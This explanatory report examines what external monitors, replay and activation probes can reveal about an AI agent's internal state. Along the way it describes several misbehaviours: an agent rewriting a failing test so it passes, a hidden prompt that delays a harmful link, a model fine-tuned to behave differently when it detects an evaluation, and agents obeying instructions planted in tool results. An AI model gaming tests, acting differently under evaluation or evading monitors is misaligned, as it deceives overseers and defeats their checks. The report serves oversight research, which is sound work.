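# What an external monitor can and cannot infer about an AI model's internal state

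## What a monitor sees and what a model computes

An external monitor is a person or program that judges an AI agent from its visible traffic, without access to the model's internals. Visible traffic means the inputs, outputs, tool calls, token counts and timings exchanged with the outside. A company that lets an agent edit its code or send its email has good reason to want such a monitor, and much of what it wants to know is about the agent's state. The agent's history may be so cluttered that the agent no longer uses it well. Its goal may have drifted from the one the user gave. It may be confused, hiding something, or leaving something it knows out of its answer. Some of these states are clear from the transcript, which is the text of a run available to the monitor, but others may be detectable only in the numbers the model computes while processing that text.

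Researchers can read some of those numbers, mostly with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect one property. A successful probe may just be detecting something that any careful reader of the transcript would have noticed. Internal access is valuable only for what it adds to such a reading, so it helps to know first what the text contains and leaves out.

### One step of a coding agent

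*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. An agent built on a language model has two parts. The model turns text into more text. The harness is ordinary code that builds the model's input, runs the tools that the model's output calls for, and adds the results to the next input. For example, the model can only output a request to open a file, which the harness then carries out.

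Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a session of this kind for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with illustrative sizes for each piece of text. A user asks the agent to fix a bug that gives people an error after the application renews their login credential. The request is 45 tokens long. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that a language model works in, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. About 7,850 tokens are already in the context window before the user types anything. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, accounts for 4,200 of them, and the rest is project conventions, notes from earlier sessions and lists of available tools and skills.

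All of this has to fit in the context window, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines as the maximum number of tokens for one call to the model, counting both input and output. Anthropic's example assumes a window of 200,000 tokens.

Inside the model, each token starts as a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer revises it using information from earlier tokens. The numbers at every stage are called activations. A model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per token in each layer would compute nearly six billion activations over the session described here, even counting only one list per layer.

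After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Beyond Indistinguishability*, a study of what outsiders can extract from commercial models, describes what follows: the 2026 paper has the service take these scores, apply its decoding settings and draw one token. The usual conversion from scores to output probabilities is

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{s_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{s_u/T}}$$

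where $s_v$ is the score of token $v$ and $T$, the temperature, is a setting that makes the draw more or less random. Many services also discard the least likely tokens before drawing. The chosen token joins the sequence and the computation runs again for the next one.

When a model's next word is drawn at random from its probabilities, the transcript records the word but not the probabilities. Suppose the agent's explanation of the bug so far reads "the credential expires too". The model may have given "early" a probability of 0.99, or it may have given "early" 0.55 and "late" 0.40. If the draw produces "early", the transcript is the same in both cases.

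The model generates a request, token by token, to read the main login file. The harness opens the file, appends its 2,400 tokens to the context and calls the model again. In Anthropic's session, the agent then reads three more files and searches the code. It explains that the application cancels the old credential too early, edits the file, adds a test, runs the tests and reports that they all pass. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user with no tool call.

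By that point the context holds about 19,700 tokens. The user at the terminal has seen 2,245 of them in full. Another 9,370 were represented only by one-line notices, such as a notice that the agent had read a certain file, and 8,070 did not appear at all. A monitor that works from the terminal display therefore has about a ninth of the text that the model was working from. A program inside the harness can log most of the rest, but not all of it, because the harness assembles and sends that text. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for example, the server adds a system message whose content the client does not control, as Bolin explains, and the model's reasoning comes back as a short summary plus an encrypted block.

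### Levels of access

The table orders the kinds of access by how close each comes to the computation itself.

| Access | What a monitor has in the login-bug session | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic metadata | Sizes, directions and times of encrypted packets | A network operator |
| Visible text | The request, tool calls, file contents, edits, final report and token counts | The customer who runs the agent |
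| Written reasoning | Also the intermediate text, such as explanations of the bug that the agent considered and dropped | The developer, and some outside auditors |
| Output probabilities | Also the tokens that nearly appeared in place of the chosen ones | The developer, and customers of some services |
| Weights | A copy of the model, through which to replay the recorded session and recompute its activations | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
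| Live activations | The numbers from the run itself, while it happens | Whoever operates the model's servers |

Metadata alone can reveal which model is running and what sort of work it is doing. *Whisper Leak* (2025) considers an observer, such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, who cannot decrypt the traffic but can record packet sizes and timings. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) measured what such an observer can infer. They sent 60 prompts to each of 10 models 100 times and trained a classifier on the packets. It identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, and picked the right category of prompt, out of six, 76.7% of the time. For groups of agents working together, it identified the type of task with up to 90.7% accuracy.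 These are closed-world results, meaning the classifier chose from a short list of candidates and had seen labelled examples of each. They don't show whether an observer could tell that an agent is confused.

Customers seldom see all of a model's reasoning text. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning of the company's models. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but the current models return no reasoning text by default. Anthropic still bills for every reasoning token, so the difference between billed and visible output gives a rough measure of how much the model reasoned. A monitor can therefore learn that the agent reasoned at length before a one-line edit, but not what it reasoned about.

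Output probabilities are becoming harder to get. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them but versions from 3.0 Pro onward do not, and that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support them, which is weak evidence that OpenAI is also restricting access. Services that do return probabilities usually give only the top 20 candidates for each token. This limit makes almost no difference for simple questions. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared full and shortened lists on yes-or-no verdicts and found that shortening them changed the detector's score by less than 0.0001, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That result does not cover more complicated cases, such as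 an agent's choice among many possible edits.

The usual vocabulary for access comes from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access (inputs and outputs only), white-box access (weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model) and a grey area in between. It adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data and the developer's own test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) includes output probabilities, retraining on custom data and even a view of some activations in the grey area, so the term "grey-box access" alone doesn't specify which of these an auditor had.

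Outside auditors mostly have the kinds of access listed near the top of the table. Charnock and colleagues found that they usually get black-box access, sometimes with the written reasoning, and often only for days. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes deeper arrangements with government institutes in the United States and Britain and with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, but notes that access still depends on what the developer allows. In principle, an auditor could replay a session without holding the weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the auditor runs arbitrary analyses on the developer's servers, and the parameters stay there.

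Replay also needs the complete input, including the hidden parts, and the conditions under which it recovers the original activations are a separate question. Reading activations live avoids that difficulty and provides them sooner. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) makes timing a main argument for internal monitoring, because logs arrive after the agent has acted, whereas a probe can read the activations just before each action. The argument is sound for logs but weaker against a monitor inside the harness. Anthropic's developer documentation describes hooks, pieces of code that run after the model has requested a tool and before the harness executes it, and a hook can reject the request. With a hook, a monitor of visible text can also check the request before anything happens to the login file. A probe can still give a warning before the request exists, and possibly detect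 a signal that the request doesn't contain.

### Three meanings of "internal state"

People use "internal state" to mean the text in a model's context, its activations, or something like a goal or a belief. A claim that is true of one of these can easily be false of another.

The text is a state in the engineering sense. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, so the server doesn't need to store anything from the previous one. Only that text and whatever is on the disk carry over between calls. A monitor with the complete context, including the encrypted parts, has this state exactly, and a probe could not add any information about it.

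Activations are the values the model computes from the text. They are as definite as the text itself, and anyone with the right access can record them exactly. In this report, "internal state" without a qualifier means the activations during a run and what an observer can read from them.

Goals and beliefs are harder to infer. Suppose the agent fails twice to fix the login bug, then rewrites the test so that it passes. Its goal may have become to make the tests pass, or it may still be trying to fix the login and have wrongly concluded that the test was at fault. The transcript may fit both readings, and so may the activations, since none of those six billion numbers is labeled. To infer a goal from the numbers, a researcher has to choose a definition of the goal, collect examples, sort them by that definition, and look for a pattern in the activations that matches the sorting.

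Tatsat and Shater trained a probe on the activations of two open-weight models to detect, before each step, whether the agent needed a tool. They labelled a tool as needed wherever the dataset's reference solution called one. They distinguish what the task requires, the model's internal signal and what the agent does. They also tested which internal features mattered by setting some to zero and observing how the probe's output changed. They say this is evidence about the monitor's readout, and they leave what causes the model's tool calls to later work. So even a very accurate probe of this kind would not establish that the model had judged a tool necessary and acted on that judgement.

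Someone with the weights can rerun the login session without the tests to see whether the agent still repairs the login, and can repeat it a thousand times with small changes. That is much better evidence than a single transcript, and it may be enough for many purposes. But somebody still has to decide which changes would distinguish a goal from a habit and how consistent the behaviour must be to count as a goal, because the weights and activations don't determine either.

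### Passive and active monitors

A passive monitor only reads what a run produces, while an active monitor can also re-run the session, or change the input and compare the results. This distinction is independent of the monitor's level of access. A probe on live activations can be entirely passive, and a customer who sees only text can be active. Pouryousef and colleagues cite two earlier methods for identifying the model behind a service. LLMmap sends its own questions and analyses the answers, while the other method only measures the timing of existing traffic.

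Casper and colleagues define black-box access to include designing inputs and submitting them to the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives this ability to make new queries as one reason to treat black-box access as the minimum for an audit. A reviewer who has only yesterday's logs of the login session has less than black-box access.

A monitor that can't see a model's output probabilities can partly make up for this by sampling the model repeatedly. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests this as a way to approximate the probabilities for closed models, though it is considerably less efficient. If an agent would make a certain edit 90% of the time, 100 repeats from the same point will estimate that figure with a standard error of about three percentage points. Rare actions are harder to detect,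 and they are often the ones that matter most to a monitor. An action the agent would take 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 repeats.

The repeats must also come from the same model, and an outsider cannot assume they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists practical problems for outside evaluators, including providers that switch to compressed or weaker models at busy times without notice.

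An active monitor can also question the agent. Anthropic's tools let a developer fork a session, so the monitor could ask the agent in the copy why it rewrote the test without disturbing the original run. But the question adds text to the context, and the model computes new activations from it. The monitor then has to use an answer produced after the agent's state has changed to infer what that state was when the agent made the edit.

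## When the visible text fixes the internal state

An observer who cannot open a system, and would disturb it by asking questions, must infer its internal state from its outputs. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has studied this problem since the engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability around 1960. A system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some finite period determine its state at the start of that period, and reconstructible if they determine its state at the end.

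Consider a cart rolling along a track at constant speed. Its state is two numbers, position and speed. Two position readings a second apart also give the speed, so a position sensor makes the cart observable. A speedometer does not, because a cart anywhere on the track would give the same readings. Linear systems like this one have a simple test. If the state changes by $x(t+1) = Ax(t)$ and the sensor reads $y(t) = Cx(t)$, the system is observable exactly when the matrix

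$$\begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

has rank $n$, the number of state variables. For the cart, the position sensor gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent, so the rank is 2. The speedometer gives (0, 1) twice, so the rank is only 1.

Language models are far from linear, so the rank test does not apply to them. The test is also unnecessary, because a language model's outputs become part of its state.

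### The model as a sliding window

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, treated a language model as a dynamical system whose state is the text in its context window. With a window of $c$ tokens, one step looks like this:

$$\mathbf{x}(t+1) = \big(x_2(t), \dots, x_c(t), u(t)\big), \qquad u(t) = \pi\big(\phi(\mathbf{x}(t))\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the model, which turns the window into scores, and $\pi$ is the rule that picks a token from those scores. The oldest token then drops out of the window, and the new one goes at the end.

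Their first theorem is that after $t$ steps the outputs determine the last $t$ tokens of the window, and after $c$ steps they determine all of it. The proof takes only a few lines, because each new token enters at the end of the window and moves one place toward the front at each later step. Suppose the window holds three tokens and the observer knows none of them. Once the model has produced "the", "login" and "fails", the window consists of those three words, whatever it held before.

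An agent with a 200,000-token window would have to write the equivalent of a long book before this method revealed its whole state. An observer who knows the starting text knows the window at every step, which makes this the more useful case. Tool results, which the equation leaves out, are more text entering the window, and a monitor that sees them can add them in the right place. Random sampling doesn't prevent the observer from tracking the window, because the observer sees each sampled token.

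Liu and colleagues use "mental state" only for the activations that the model computes from the text in its window. (The "feelings" in the title come from a dictionary definition that they apply partly in jest, and they take no position on whether models are sentient.) If $\phi$ is a fixed function, each window yields one set of activations, so a transcript with a known start and no hidden prompt has exactly one sequence of activations behind it. In the paper's terms, the set of indistinguishable state trajectories has one member.

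### Hidden prompts

Suppose a company runs two purchasing agents on the same model. One agent's hidden system prompt sets a spending limit of $100, and the other's sets a limit of $200. Employees ask for a $40 keyboard, a $90 chair and a $900 laptop. Both agents buy the keyboard and the chair and refuse the laptop, in the same words. A passive monitor couldn't tell which agent it was watching until someone asked for an item priced between the two limits, such as a $150 desk.

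The two windows contained different text all along, so the activations differed too, and at least two state trajectories fit the same traffic. An active monitor, which can send its own requests, could find the spending limit with ten well-chosen ones if it knew that the prompt contained a whole-dollar limit between $1 and $1,024. But a hidden prompt can contain anything, and a monitor that doesn't suspect a spending limit has no reason to send those requests.

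Liu and colleagues measured how often different hidden prompts lead to identical text. They gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, two older open-weight models, 100 different one-token system prompts and always took the model's top-scoring token. Even after 100 tokens of output, the largest group of prompts with identical text contained about 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. When they optimised a user prompt to expose the differences, the largest group for GPT-2 fell to about 1% of 1,000 candidates. These percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents, because real system prompts can run to thousands of tokens and would presumably leave more traces in the output.

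Someone can also create this ambiguity deliberately. Liu and colleagues also searched for hidden prompts, made of arbitrary numbers rather than words, that would change the output only after a delay. When asked whether language models are dangerous, LLaMA-2-7B gave the same opening sentence with one of these prompts as with a harmless prompt, but then told the user to visit a link. The search took less than ten minutes on old consumer graphics cards.

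These experiments compared only the model's top choice at each step. A service that samples at random gives away more, because two prompts with the same likeliest words usually assign them slightly different probabilities. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, proved that with known weights and unlimited sampled output, the true hidden prompt $s^*$ fits better than any other. The average misfit of a candidate prompt $s$ is

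$$\mathcal{L}(s) = H(p_{s^*}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{s^*} \,\|\, p_s)$$

averaged over the queries. The first term is the randomness of the model's own answers, which is the same for every candidate. The second measures how far the candidate's probabilities are from the true ones, and under mild conditions it is zero only for the true prompt.

In principle, then, a monitor with the weights could tell the purchasing agents apart without waiting for the desk. But if a word in their replies has a probability of 0.50 under one spending limit and 0.51 under the other, a reliable test needs roughly 20,000 draws of that word. The monitor also has to come up with the right candidate prompts. Hu and colleagues told a 7-billion-parameter model to love a particular animal, had it continue 10,000 number sequences, and tried to recover the instruction from the numbers. Their method named the animal in 18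 of 20 runs. One earlier method named it in 7, and seven others never did. Even the successful prompts recovered only the theme, not the wording, and they fit the data less well than the real prompt. A prompt that mentioned the purchasing agent's spending limit but got the figure wrong would be of little use.

### What replay needs

An observer with the weights and the whole text can run the transcript through a copy of the model instead of guessing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for checking that a provider ran the model it advertised. The verifier feeds in the prompt and the recorded output together, and one pass gives the activations at every position. This is cheaper than generating the text again. It is also more stable, because the recorded token goes in at each position even where the copy would have chosen a different one, so a small numerical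 difference cannot change the text that follows.

The monitor's copy of the model has to match the one the provider ran, including its numerical precision. If the provider switched to a compressed model without announcing it, replaying the text through the copy would not reproduce the original internal state.

Even an exact copy of a model may not compute the same numbers. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, services give varying results mainly because their load changes. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number in the batch affects how the chips divide up the sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different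 activations at busy and quiet times. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also matter, and that in reasoning models a rounding difference in the first few tokens can grow into a different line of reasoning.

Replay avoids most of that growth, and Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when the runs shared a random seed. Replay recovers a close approximation of the internal state. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some parts of the network, and the approximation may be worse for them because the choice of parts can depend on other customers' requests in the same batch.

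Missing text is a more serious problem than rounding. Many different chains of reasoning can end in the same one-line answer, and each leaves different activations. A replay that omits the hidden reasoning computes the state the model would have had if it had answered without thinking, rather than its state in the actual run.

Compaction replaces an agent's long history with a shorter summary. A monitor that logged every message then has more text than the model does, but still lacks the model's state. If the provider writes the summary on its own servers and keeps it there, the monitor cannot reconstruct it from the log, because the summary was generated by random sampling.

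Notes in a file affect the model only once the harness loads them into the context, and then they are text like any other. Some designs instead carry numbers forward outside the text, so the visible text may not fix the internal state. Liu and colleagues built versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B with a hidden slot that stored a blend of the top-scoring tokens from the previous step. They revealed the starting text but not how many tokens, from 1 to 20, went into the blend. Up to about 80% of the possible trajectories for GPT-2, and 30% for LLaMA-2-7B, produced identical text. The researchers also proved that some models that feed back vectors of numbers instead of tokens are neither observable nor reconstructible.

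In the slot experiment, though, the ambiguity arose because the number of tokens in the blend was undisclosed. Anyone who knew that number could have recomputed the slot at every step. The same reasoning applies to Mamba, a type of model that carries a block of numbers from token to token instead of looking back over the text. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) examines whether inputs and outputs determine that block, and uses a test from control theory to find the components that hardly affect the output. An outsider would struggle to estimate those components, but an observer with the weights, the starting state and all the inputs can compute them directly by replaying the run. The monitor lacks the starting state if the service carries the block over from a session the monitor never saw.

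Finally, replay assumes that the transcript is genuine. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, compute its activations and pass every check on them. Matching activations show that the model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Cryptography alone doesn't solve this problem. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which offers mathematical proofs that a model's computation was done correctly, warns that a proof about a replay is not evidence that the earlier run took place.

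Keeping the original activations would help, but they take up a lot of storage. *TOPLOC* (2025) estimates that storing only the last layer's activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes with a 70-billion-parameter model. Its method stores a fingerprint less than a thousandth of that size, which a third party can later compare with a replay.

### When the weights are unknown

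A customer of a closed model may have every word of the transcript and still be unable to compute a single activation. All such a customer can do is test how the model behaves, and many different models could pass the same tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a formal argument about alignment, meaning whether a model's goals and constraints are the ones its developers intended. The argument has three premises:

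1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The model can respond to cues that go along with being tested, such as a standard safety preamble.
3. At least two hypotheses about the model's alignment predict the same behaviour in all the tested situations and different behaviour elsewhere.

Therefore, no test within that set can distinguish the two hypotheses. In the proof, the probability of each possible test record is a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's responses. These probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so each record is as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

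The argument is valid, but its third premise already assumes the conclusion, that the tests cannot separate the two hypotheses. The second premise isn't needed. The purchasing agents satisfy the other two without any idea that someone is testing them, as long as nobody asks for anything between $100 and $200. Test cues do add a reason to expect that more testing of the same kind won't help, because the model can recognise the new tests as well.

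Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In testing, blue guardrails always mark the safe route, and one agent takes a shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing. Over 100,000 test episodes, it failed 0.008% of the time, compared with 0.009% for an agent that always avoids lava. In a second setting, where half the layouts had no guardrails, the shortcut-taking agent failed 48.4% of the time and the lava-avoiding agent 0.024%.

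Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer the objection that training favours simple behaviour and so is unlikely to produce a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. From about 1,500 examples, the model learned to output a "refuse" label after a preamble announcing an evaluation and a "comply" label after one announcing deployment. With the original preambles, it was right every time on new prompts. This shows that such a switch is easy to train on purpose, but it is little evidence about how often one appears when nobody intends it.

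The switch was also crude, because the model had learned to react to particular phrases. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the preambles, the model gave a valid label in only 960 of 2,880 cases, and 959 of those labels were "refuse", whichever setting the preamble described. An evaluator who varied the wording would have quickly noticed something strange.

The paper also contains a more constructive result, which limits how differently a model can behave in testing and in use:

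$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

$V$ is the largest gap between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the model's observations reveal about which setting it is in, from 0 for nothing to about 0.69 for certainty. If tests look exactly like ordinary use, the gap is zero. But to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point with this bound, an evaluator would have to reduce $I(Z;R)$ to 0.00005. Even then, the model could take a rare but disastrous action in ordinary use that it never takes in tests.

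The theorem concerns certainty, so an evaluator may still have good grounds for thinking one hypothesis far more probable than another, for instance from knowing how the developer trained the model. The theorem also does not cover unlimited testing, but such testing is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs just 20 tokens long. Even complete knowledge of a model's behaviour would not determine its activations. An engineer can reorder the units in a layer and rearrange the connecting weights to match, which changes the order of the activations but leaves every output the same.

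Santos-Grueiro suggests adding activations to the evidence, because two models might behave alike in every test and still compute their answers differently. Activations would distinguish the purchasing agents, but they don't resolve every ambiguity. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives the example of a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded, where the study exists in one possible world but not in another. A model that sees only the question responds the same way in both worlds, and the paper concludes that a supervisor reading only the text cannot verify the model's honesty. It proposes exporting the output probabilities as well. In this example, however, the model and the question are the same in both worlds, so the output probabilities and activations are identical too. Internal signals may reveal that a model is unsure, but only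 checking the literature can settle whether the study exists.

### Determined but not yet readable

Given the weights, a monitor can also infer the text from the activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that for almost all possible weights, different inputs produce different activations at the last token. They checked billions of pairs of inputs on six models and found no pair with the same activations. They also recovered exact prompts from the activations of a single layer by trying tokens at each position until the computed activations matched the observed ones. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth functions, and heavy rounding or a deliberate choice of weights can break the result.

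For an observer who has the weights, the complete input text and the activations determine each other, at least up to rounding. The model's answer alone may not determine the activations, since it can leave out much of what the model computed. Strictly, a probe on the activations adds no information for an observer who also has the input text, but it can still be very useful. Similarly, a chess position and the rules determine whether White can force a win, but people often can't tell by looking at the board, so a program that could work it out would be useful.

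Recomputing the activations also doesn't reveal which of them matter. The two purchasing agents have different activations from the first request onward, and a replay of both runs would show this. But the activations would also differ if both agents had a limit of $100 and one of the prompts contained an extra comma. To learn the limit from the activations, an observer has to distinguish differences caused by the limit from those caused by incidental details such as a comma.

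## What a probe reading shows

A probe learns from many labelled examples which differences between activations matter. Suppose a monitor has the weights of the model behind the two purchasing agents and has to determine, from the activations alone, whether an agent has the $100 or the $200 limit.

### Building a linear probe

The builder runs each agent 500 times and knows the correct label for every run in advance. Both groups get the same requests, and their hidden prompts vary in wording, length and punctuation in the same way. If the $200 prompts tended to be longer, the probe might learn to detect length.

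For each run, the builder records the activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token before the agent's reply. There is no standard choice of layer or token. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) used the last token of the prompt and tried six layers. *Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) used the layer 80% of the way through the model. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a layer near the middle and averaged the scores of all the tokens.

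Each run now has a list of numbers, $x$, and a label. Logistic regression turns the list into a probability that the limit is $100:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant. Fitting chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average of $-\log p$ over the $100 runs and $-\log(1-p)$ over the $200 runs. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a run's score depends only on how far along that direction its activations lie. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* with as few as ten labelled pairs.

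A good fit to the training runs is almost no evidence that a probe works. With 5,000 activations per run and only 1,000 runs, a linear probe can nearly always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The builder therefore has to test it on other runs, preferably of a different kind. A probe trained on orders for office furniture could be tested on flight bookings, or on prompts that give the limit in words instead of figures. Overlap between training and test data is easy to miss. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that 207 of the 969 requests in a published test set about refusals also appeared in its training set. Removing them didn't lower the probe's score in that case.

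The usual metric is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three $100 runs, the positive cases, score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four $200 runs, the negative cases, score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes 12 pairs. The run at 0.9 scores above all four $200 runs, and the runs at 0.7 and 0.4 each score above three, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83.

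AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score in the example by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.83, but an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would never go off.

### Decodable, used, or missing from the text

A high AUROC on new kinds of runs shows that a probe can decode the spending limit from the activations. It doesn't show that the agent uses the same signal when it refuses a desk, or that the monitor needed activations to learn the limit. Experiments with the board game Othello show how much these claims can differ.

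In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random games, written only as lists of the squares played. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy, because a model trained without games from one of the four possible openings did nearly as well when tested on games from all four.

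Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer of the model. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the model with random weights, and it got about 26% wrong.

As van Duijn and colleagues point out, the extra layer lets the probe do its own computation, so it may be working out the board itself from traces of the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With the new labels, a linear probe was right on over 99% of squares, compared with 75% for black and white. A linear probe can do little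 more than weigh and add its inputs, so the model must have done most of the computation.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this board by editing it. Partway through a game, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They then counted the errors in the model's predicted moves, judged against the legal moves on the edited board. The average was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by simply adding the probe's direction to the activations.

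This is strong evidence that the model uses the board, though the board may not be its only way of arriving at a move. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the model often finished computing the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. Editing the board still changed the model's moves in those positions.

However, a short program that implements the rules of these games can work out the board from the list of moves, without the activations. So the board is decodable and the model uses it, but it isn't privileged information (information that an outsider with the same text couldn't recover).

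Other properties can be decoded from a model's activations without any evidence that the model uses them. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is about to state a falsehood. In all seven models studied, pushing the activations along the probe's direction failed to correct the errors. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the researchers may have pushed at the wrong layer or by the wrong amount. A monitor may not need the model to use the signal, as long as the signal continues to correlate with falsehoods.

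The full input text determines a model's activations, but real readers miss things in the text. To judge whether a monitor needed the activations, we can therefore compare its probe with a good text-only reader that sees the same text at the same moment. The text-only reader can be a simple classifier that counts words or a language model that reads the transcript. Another good control is a probe on the activations of a different model that reads the same transcript. If this second probe detects the first model's confusion equally well, the evidence of confusion was in the text.

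A monitor that can see the purchasing agents' prompts can read the spending limit there, so a probe for the limit is useful only when the prompts are hidden.

Sadhu and colleagues show how a probe can score well and still detect the wrong property. They studied detectors that classify whether a case breaks a written rule. In one example, the rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept it for 400. Replacing the rule with an unrelated one should change the detector's output, but none of the fast detectors they tested, including their own probe, responded reliably to this change. Their probe had apparently learned what wrongdoing generally sounds like, and on unfamiliar datasets a word-counting classifier matched its average AUROC of 0.728.

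They also scored random directions, selecting the best in the same way they had selected the probe. The selected directions averaged 0.557, so 0.5 is too low a baseline for a probe chosen this way.

### From a score to an alarm

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 10 are bad. A monitor detects 90% of bad steps and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. It will raise about 9 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve is real. The monitor would still look excellent by the usual measure, AUROC, which would be about 0.995 if the scores of good and bad steps followed bell curves of equal width.

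For about half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 0.1% with no loss of detection. AUROC gives little indication of whether that is possible, because it averages over all pairs of cases, while a false-alarm rate that low depends on the few harmless steps with the highest scores.

A ranking also doesn't supply a threshold. The probe in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) scored vulnerable code higher than its repaired version in 61% to 67% of pairs, for types of weakness absent from its training. But a coding agent usually writes only one version, so the monitor needs a threshold to decide whether that version's score is high enough to stop it. The paper lists calibrating a threshold as the main step still needed before deployment.

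Gao tested thresholds on four tasks, each with a false-alarm limit of 5% or 10%. Gao chose the thresholds using separate harmless cases, so that false alarms would stay within the limit with 95% confidence, and fixed them before scoring the test cases.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected with a 5% budget | Detected with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request has high stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
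| The model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent will obey instructions planted in a tool result | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| A browser agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

The monitors in the first two rows combine activations with text, and the other two use activations alone. Gao had set 80% detection at both budgets as the minimum for a usable alarm, and no monitor reached it. That minimum is a judgment call, and an operator with no better option might accept 72%.

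In the planted-instructions test, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of 38 positive cases. Part of the gap arises because Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts but counted detections over cases, each consisting of ten attempts at the same task. An alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the 5% false-alarm budget. Gao set the threshold for that budget at the second-highest score among 100 calibration cases, each represented by its highest-scoring harmless attempt. A few harmless attempts with unusually high scores were enough to push the threshold above every positive case's score.

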